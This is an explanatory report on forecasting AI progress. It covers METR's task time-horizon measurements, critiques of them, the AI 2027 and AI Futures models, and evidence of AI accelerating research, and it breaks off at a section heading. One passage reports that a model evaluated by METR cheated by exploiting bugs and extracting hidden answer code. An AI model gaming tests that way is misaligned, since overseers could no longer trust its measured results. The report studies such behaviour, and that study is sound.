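METR introduced the time horizon in Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates how difficult a task an AI can complete. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

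METR begins by paying people to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

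Each AI then attempts every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look at suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

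Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, from METR's data file, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (released in April 2026) had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. These figures imply a *k* of about 0.8. On that curve, the model would have a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

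### Version 1.1 and the shortage of long tasks

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its test suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The new suite left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent progress look faster.

| Period | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
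|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure for version 1.1 uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models. The recent trend steepened because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Changing the tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

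To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but long tasks are still scarce. Only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a plausible range of five to 66 hours. By February, METR considered the expanded suite nearly saturated, and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

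Horizon estimates depend more on the method of analysis when few tasks are hard enough to test the newest models. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The way METR scores cheating has a much larger effect. Its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found that the model often exploited bugs or broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

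The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

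Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may account for some of the apparent speed-up. It can't account for all of it, because horizons also grew quickly beyond 30 minutes. Between February and November 2025, the horizon on version 1.1 rose from an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of less than four months.

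METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20 and adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so METR still has few long tasks with measured times.

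### From three hours to a work-year

Suppose the target is an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that would take a skilled person a full work-year, or about 2,000 hours. In May 2026, METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. The target is about 645 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times. That would take about 37 months at four months per doubling, or 65 months at seven.

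If the target is three work-years instead of one, the horizon needs another 1.6 doublings, because 2 to the power of 1.6 is about three.

The November update allows a later starting point. Its work-week horizon is about 40 hours, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. For recent models, the 80% horizon has been a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so here it would be four to ten hours. Naam's figures imply six to nine hours, using Epoch's index, and the table uses eight.

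| Starting point | Target | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | One work-year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | Three work-years | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |
| 8 hours at 80%, November 2026 | One work-year | 8.0 | July 2029 | July 2031 |
| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | One work-year | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |

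Six months of new results barely changed the forecast, as one would expect if the trend had continued. The forecast date depends most on the growth rate, and choosing between the faster and slower trends moves it by more than two years. By comparison, the uncertainty range for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, 1.6 to 6.7 hours, is about one doubling in each direction, or four months on the faster trend.

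METR judged that in early 2026 companies' best unreleased models probably had an 80% horizon of three to four hours, compared with about an hour and a half for public ones. An internal system might therefore reach any of these targets a few months before public models do.

### Real work is messier than the tests

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges. Software can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, few require economizing on a scarce resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also argues that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

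The complaint about the sample weakens forecasts less than it seems to, because ErnestScribbler's results suggest that errors in human times mostly change the level of the time horizon rather than its growth rate. Even a 2.3-fold change in that level would shift the dates by only about five months on the faster trend.

The gap between tests and real work is more serious. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole by people rather than scored automatically. Its November update includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and that models were also worse than people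 at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. Similarly, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

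Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR expected some gap because a specialist who knows a project can work up to ten times as fast as a skilled newcomer, but these gaps are considerably larger.

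If the gap stayed the same, it would only delay the forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in January 2031 on the faster trend and April 2034 on the slower one. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, which supports treating the gap as a delay. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

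The dates that a trend implies may depend on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

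That calculation is rough, and the 80% points lie far outside the two length bands. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, agents could be getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. If so, the 50% trend would be a poor guide to when a company could stop checking the agents' work.

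In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls 50% success a low bar and wants to see results at 95% or 99%. On Mythos Preview's fitted curve, the horizon would be about 27 minutes at 95% and between three and four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Its 50% and 80% trends have similar slopes, so it expects similar slopes at higher success rates. If so, reaching a given horizon at 99% instead of 50% would take about eight more doublings, or roughly 33 months on the faster trend. OpenAI's figures give reason to doubt that the slopes would be so similar on real work.

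### What length of task would be enough?

No one has shown that an AI with a work-year horizon could replace an engineer, let alone automate most intellectual work. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour job. The human times come from people who are new to the project, the tasks cover only a few fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

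A forecaster can reply by choosing a demanding target and adding time for whatever it leaves out. Under exponential growth, a longer target delays the forecast date fairly little. Making the target ten times as long adds only 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at four months per doubling and 23 months at seven. A hundredfold increase would move the date by about two years on the faster trend.

The reply works only if longer tasks eventually cover the missing skills. Someone who has finished a 2,000-hour programming project alone may still be bad at negotiating with a supplier, and a 20,000-hour project wouldn't necessarily help. A long horizon is a reasonable stand-in for automation in software, where the tasks at least resemble the work. But AGI as LEAP's panel uses the term covers all mainly non-physical occupations, so the extrapolation probably gives an early date for one part of that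 milestone.

The required time horizon could also be shorter than a work-year. A company could have people divide a large project into smaller tasks for AI and check the results. METR designs its tasks so that they can't be split this way, and it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But many real projects can be split, so AI could take over much of the work in a profession well before its horizon reached a work-year.

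### Will the trend bend?

Growth in AI time horizons could speed up for two reasons. First, long tasks may mostly require general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. An engineer who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project as well, and an AI that acquired these skills might likewise handle tasks of almost any length. Its horizon would then rise much faster than an exponential curve. Second, AI could speed up the research that lengthens its own horizon. The AI Futures Project includes both possibilities in a model that uses time horizons, and METR thinks the second may already be happening at Anthropic.

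METR looked for faster-than-exponential growth in its original data. A hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date, fit the data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much worse than an exponential curve did. Doubling times since then have been shorter than the old average, but over two years, a permanent change to a faster exponential trend would look much the same as faster-than-exponential growth.

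The case for a slowdown rests partly on how companies achieved the recent gains. Reinforcement learning once used a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The gains from letting models think for longer have a similar limit, which is one reason forecasters switched to later dates in 2025. On this view, the four-month doubling time is temporary and will return to something closer to seven months.

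The available data show no sign of this yet. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but one may still exist. If the doubling time returned to seven months now, the 80% work-year horizon would arrive in mid-2031, two years later than on the faster trend.

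### The missing-abilities argument

Some skeptics accept the trend on benchmarks but think current methods lack an ability that jobs require. They most often mention continual learning. A company normally fixes a model's internal settings when training ends. After that, the model can use the text it is given, but it doesn't build up skill from one week to the next as an employee does. Karpathy gave this as one reason for his ten-year forecast in October 2025, saying that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, had argued a few months earlier that people are valuable at work mainly because they gather context and learn from their own failures.

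Developers have partial substitutes. A model can keep notes and reread them, use a longer working memory, or be trained further on records of earlier work. The main question is whether these substitutes are good enough, or whether AGI needs a discovery that no trend in compute can predict.

If the skeptics are right, AI should advance quickly on self-contained tasks and struggle with work that depends on experience in one workplace. The results from 2026 fit that description fairly well. On METR's tasks, which need no background knowledge of a project, models have reached those that take a person about a week, but none of the six models Epoch tried met the standard it sets for employees. In October, agents working alone still succeeded less than half the time on OpenAI's own research tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

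But the same results are evidence against a hard limit. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, a larger proportional increase than on shorter tasks. If the lack of continual learning had stopped progress on long tasks, the success rate on those tasks should have improved least. Developers seem able to reduce this handicap, at least for work that takes less than a day.

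None of these studies separates learning from the other things that make real work hard, such as vague instructions and quality that is difficult to judge. A better test would give people and models 50 tasks in a row from the same project and compare how much each improved between the first task and the last. If people improved a lot and models with notes hardly improved, a forecaster should lengthen any timeline based on METR's trend.

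Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, more than from larger models. If so, that would weaken forecasts based on training compute. It would weaken forecasts based on time horizons less, because METR tests each model together with tools and the software that runs it. Those forecasts would then depend on how many more improvements of that kind developers can find.

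### Power, chips, data and money

All of these trends depend on companies continuing to expand. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each physical constraint would allow, and concluded that developers could probably carry out a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. That run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training and would keep growth in training compute at roughly fourfold a year.

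| Constraint | What Epoch expected to be available by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
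| Delays as data move between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power and chips looked like the tightest constraints. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A single site would need to be near the top of Epoch's range to reach 2 × 10^29 operations, so developers would probably have to link data centers in several regions. The data estimate has the widest range because it depends on how much a model can learn from images and video. These projections date from 2024 and describe what was feasible, not what companies would choose to build.

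That choice depends on money. Epoch expected the 2030 run to require hundreds of billions of dollars for chips, data centers and power. Investors will pay for that only if each generation of models earns enough, or is expected to earn enough, to justify the next. Funding could therefore limit scaling before the supply of electricity does.

A stall in 2030 would come too late to affect the faster trend, on which the 80% horizon reaches a work-year in 2029. On the slower trend, starting from Naam's 16 minutes, only about seven of the 13 doublings would happen by the end of 2030. If compute then stopped growing, better algorithms alone would increase effective compute at about 40% of the old rate. If the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, each doubling would take about 17 months instead of seven, and the horizon would reach a work-year around 2039 instead of 2034. Even 2039 may be too early,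 since researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

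## How do forecasters model AI that automates AI research?

Extrapolating a trend assumes that research continues at roughly its present pace. That pace could rise if AI starts doing the research that improves AI, so forecasters need to model how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. The best-known models of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, which has published five sets of forecasts since April 2025. These models developed from an older approach that estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need but left out this feedback.

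### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She based her estimates on biological "anchors" because general intelligence has already evolved in nature. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another is all the computation performed over the course of evolution to produce that brain. For other anchors, she started from the size of the brain or the genome and estimated how much training a model of that size would need.

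The estimates range from about 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52 for evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a probability for each amount of computation. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much more developers would spend. Her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by a given year was roughly the chance that the largest affordable training run would be big enough. Her median estimate was about 2050.

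Because the estimates span 28 orders of magnitude, the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each. GPT-4's training used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, more than the lowest estimate, without producing anything transformative. In 2022, Cotra kept the same basic model but moved her median to 2040. She now thought transformative AI would need to do less than she had assumed, and that scaling up existing methods was more likely to be enough.

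Epoch AI reviewed five formal models and asked its staff how much they trusted each. The staff gave half the weight to biological anchors and 28% to a model by Tom Davidson, which treats the years of AI research since 1956 as a run of failed attempts and gives a median date after 2100. The weighted average of all five models had a median of 2089, while a similar average of judgment-based forecasts came to 2045. Models that tracked the inputs to AI gave earlier dates than models that used only the historical record, so the average depended mostly on which approach the staff preferred.

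Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model added the missing feedback, in which research speeds up as AI takes over more research tasks. It splits AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The model originally gave 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms, and that GATE, a similar model from Epoch, gives 2034.

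### The feedback loop in mathematics

Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI performance a company gets from each unit of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. A common way to relate them is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research effort adds up. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth that the same effort produces by about 19%.

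Now suppose AIs do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, that factor is 0.81. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 64 months in total. With β at 0.6, every doubling would take 12 months. With β at 0.9, the second would take 14.8 months and the third 18.2. Fully automated research therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β. The result is sensitive because it depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody knows well.

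This is the equation Roodman fitted to world output, with λ − β in place of his *B*. Here too, the infinite series of doublings can't actually happen, so the useful question is how many fast doublings occur before something else limits growth.

### Experiments need computing power

The most obvious obstacle is that research requires computing power as well as labor. Researchers usually have to train a model to test a new training method, and a company has a limited number of chips. Suppose labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the labor while the number of chips stays the same, λ − β in the formula becomes λ/2 − β. With the numbers above, that is exactly zero, which gives steady exponential growth instead of an explosion.

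*AI 2027* argues that smarter researchers would get more from the same chips. Its co-author Scott Alexander attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms, and reasons that making algorithmic progress ten times as fast would speed up overall progress fivefold with no added compute. But his calculation doesn't show that researchers could find better algorithms ten times as fast without running ten times as many experiments. How much the need for experiments would slow research is very uncertain. In the AI Futures Model, the authors' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research is about twofold to 200-fold.

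Published estimates of this feedback differ just as much. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speedup that AI gave to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In its December 2025 successor, the median ratio was 1.2, so each doubling took longer than the last. But the doublings sped up in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, and 17% of the simulations were at least as fast as *AI 2027*.

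These figures assume that AI has fully automated the research, that only its judgment about what to study improves, and that no chips are added. They measure the research speedup rather than *A*, so they aren't direct estimates of λ and β. Most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 came from a single new estimate of how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions, which the authors based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

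### How *AI 2027* got its date

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, pass human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. *AI 2027* came with a timelines model, and many readers took the scenario's timing to be the model's output.

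Lifland told AXRP that the first draft of the AI 2027 scenario dates from early 2024, before the team made its timelines and takeoff forecasts. Moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work, so the forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning and helped to space out the milestones.

The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend to the task length that a superhuman coder would need to handle. Lifland set that length at ten years, and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The method then added time for the AI to become cheap and fast, and subtracted time because AI would help researchers along the way. The other method estimated when AI would max out a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then how long it would take to close the remaining gaps to real work. With Lifland's inputs, the two methods gave medians in 2027 and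 2028. His own forecast was later than either because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found.

### What titotal found

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in June 2025. titotal objected most strongly to the "superexponential" curve, which the forecasters weighted about as heavily as an ordinary exponential. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, before any speedup from AI research. The doubling times therefore add up to ten times the first one, and the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. That date is the same whether AI can currently do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones.

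titotal also ran the model backward and found that it fit the past badly. It even implied that earlier AI had slowed researchers down. And the past data could not choose between futures anyway. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each both matched METR's measurements closely, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* traced much of the poor fit to a bug. To estimate the research speedup halfway between the present value of 1.1 and the value of 8.5 for a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric average of the two, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing this moved the median forecast about nine months later. All the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and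 lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The response also conceded that a graph the forecasters had promoted on social media did not represent the model's typical output.

They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than the original 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. On the 15-nanosecond problem, they replied that a less capable starting point should also have a slower first doubling, which would push the whole curve later.

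Both replies are reasonable, but neither establishes when the curve bends. Lifland's intuition was that it would bend noticeably once AI could do tasks lasting weeks to months, which would make the chosen formula too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months if each doubling is 10% easier than the last, and in 80 months if each is 5% easier. The available data can't distinguish these rates, so titotal was right on this point that the forecast follows from the assumption.

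### Coding, research taste and the intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, covers the whole path from coding assistants to superintelligence. It starts with the arrival of an Automated Coder. It estimates how much effective compute this requires by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI, and for each doubling of task length becoming easier than the last.

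Once an Automated Coder exists, running experiments is quick and choosing them becomes the main constraint. This skill is called research taste, the ability to set directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. An AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher is called a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long it takes to reach that level depends on how good the AI's taste already is, how fast it improves and how much research has to wait for chips.

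From there AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. To count as superintelligent, an AI must exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. In other simulations self-improvement peters out, and further progress has to wait for more chips.

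The authors say plainly that only some of the inputs have data behind them and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its recent growth | METR's measurements, though each author picks a doubling time |
| Chips and staff at the leading company | Past data, followed by a judgment about how growth slows |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgment |
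| How much easier each doubling gets | Judgment, with a median of 8% |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Analogy with other skills, later adjusted after an evaluation by P-Zero Research |
| Value of a top researcher's experiments compared with a median researcher's | The authors' estimate, about four times |
| How research skill translates into general ability | A very rough judgment |

Inputs set by judgment can affect a forecast more than measured ones. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with a plain exponential and changed nothing else, his forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the shorter recent doubling time of about four months brought the exponential version back to 2030.

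Each author then adjusts the model's answer by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

### Five forecasts in 19 months

The authors' medians have moved in both directions.

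| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI for Kokotajlo, superhuman coder for Lifland | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 delay came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved about five years later. Two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it fully automates coding. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so AI that doubled research effort would have doubled the pace of progress forever. Expecting slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute used for experiments.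 Updated inputs, mainly for the time-horizon trend, added the last year. The authors say these corrections changed their views more than anything that had happened in AI since April.

In April 2026 AI Futures moved its forecast dates earlier, this time because of new evidence. METR's revised test suite showed faster recent growth in time horizons, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one. AI Futures also gave some weight to repeated statements by researchers inside AI companies that automated research was close.

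By August the authors had become uncomfortable relying on time horizons, partly because they couldn't say how long a horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

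Kokotajlo used the uplift method with a current uplift of 2x. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. But estimates of current uplift varied. METR's were 1.04x to 1.2x, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4x. With the same doubling time, a starting uplift of 1.2x would move the date to about May 2029, and 4x would move it to September 2027.

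All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a weak reason because he guessed the inputs to each method, and AI Futures concedes that the authors may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed what they already thought. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs. The same update slowed the later stages, because an AI company has to complete a training run before it benefits from better software.

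*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) responds to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. The authors infer that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

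### Old modes and new medians

The year in the title *AI 2027* was close to most of the authors' modes, and their medians were later. After the December 2025 model came out, some press reports compared 2027 with the authors' new medians and described a delay of many years. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved four years, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, but counting from 2027 would make the shift eight years.

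The same mix-up can now mislead readers in the other direction. The November update makes a stronger claim than the original forecast, although its title, which says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", sounds like a return to that forecast. In April 2025 the authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive by the end of that year.

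### How much should the November surprise change?

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Others were also surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

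If METR's estimate is right, the model badly underestimated how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding. The authors had made this part of the model more conservative in December 2025. They were right to fix errors in the old version, but the smaller speedups they chose now look too low.

The estimate might also be too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3x to 3x. At 1.3x, with 80% of the increase due to AI, the AI-driven speedup would be only about 1.24x, within the range Greenblatt expected. The August model gave a very low probability to a speedup as large as 1.7x, so anyone who put some trust in that model should suspect that the true figure is lower.

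Lifland and colleagues made the new forecast with six methods.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Self-reported gains from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
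| Uplift per index point | The growing gain from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough for an explosion | 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecasting methods agree fairly well, but several use figures from Anthropic over the same short period. If the company's recent progress came partly from a one-time expansion of expensive training methods, most of the forecasts would give dates that are too early.

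The filtered model is the hardest to interpret. It keeps only the simulations from the August model that matched the new evidence. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would have reached 1.7x, so a forecast of February 2027 depends on a small and unusual group. Filtering is the right procedure if the model's structure is sound and only its inputs were wrong. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may have matched November's figure for the wrong reasons, and their predictions for later dates are not informative. The authors looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and acknowledged that the modeling might contain mistakes.

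The date moved later when the authors required the simulations to match one more piece of evidence, a 1.2x speedup in May 2026. Most runs that reached 1.7x by November had been growing even faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x over those months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. Naam rejects the early dates because of the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work.

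Lifland's median has moved by about a year and a half or more in three of the four revisions, sometimes because of an error in the model and sometimes because of news. Another shift of that size within a year, in either direction, would not be surprising.

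## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in November mainly because of an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. It is the most detailed outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is very hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

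### What METR saw inside Anthropic

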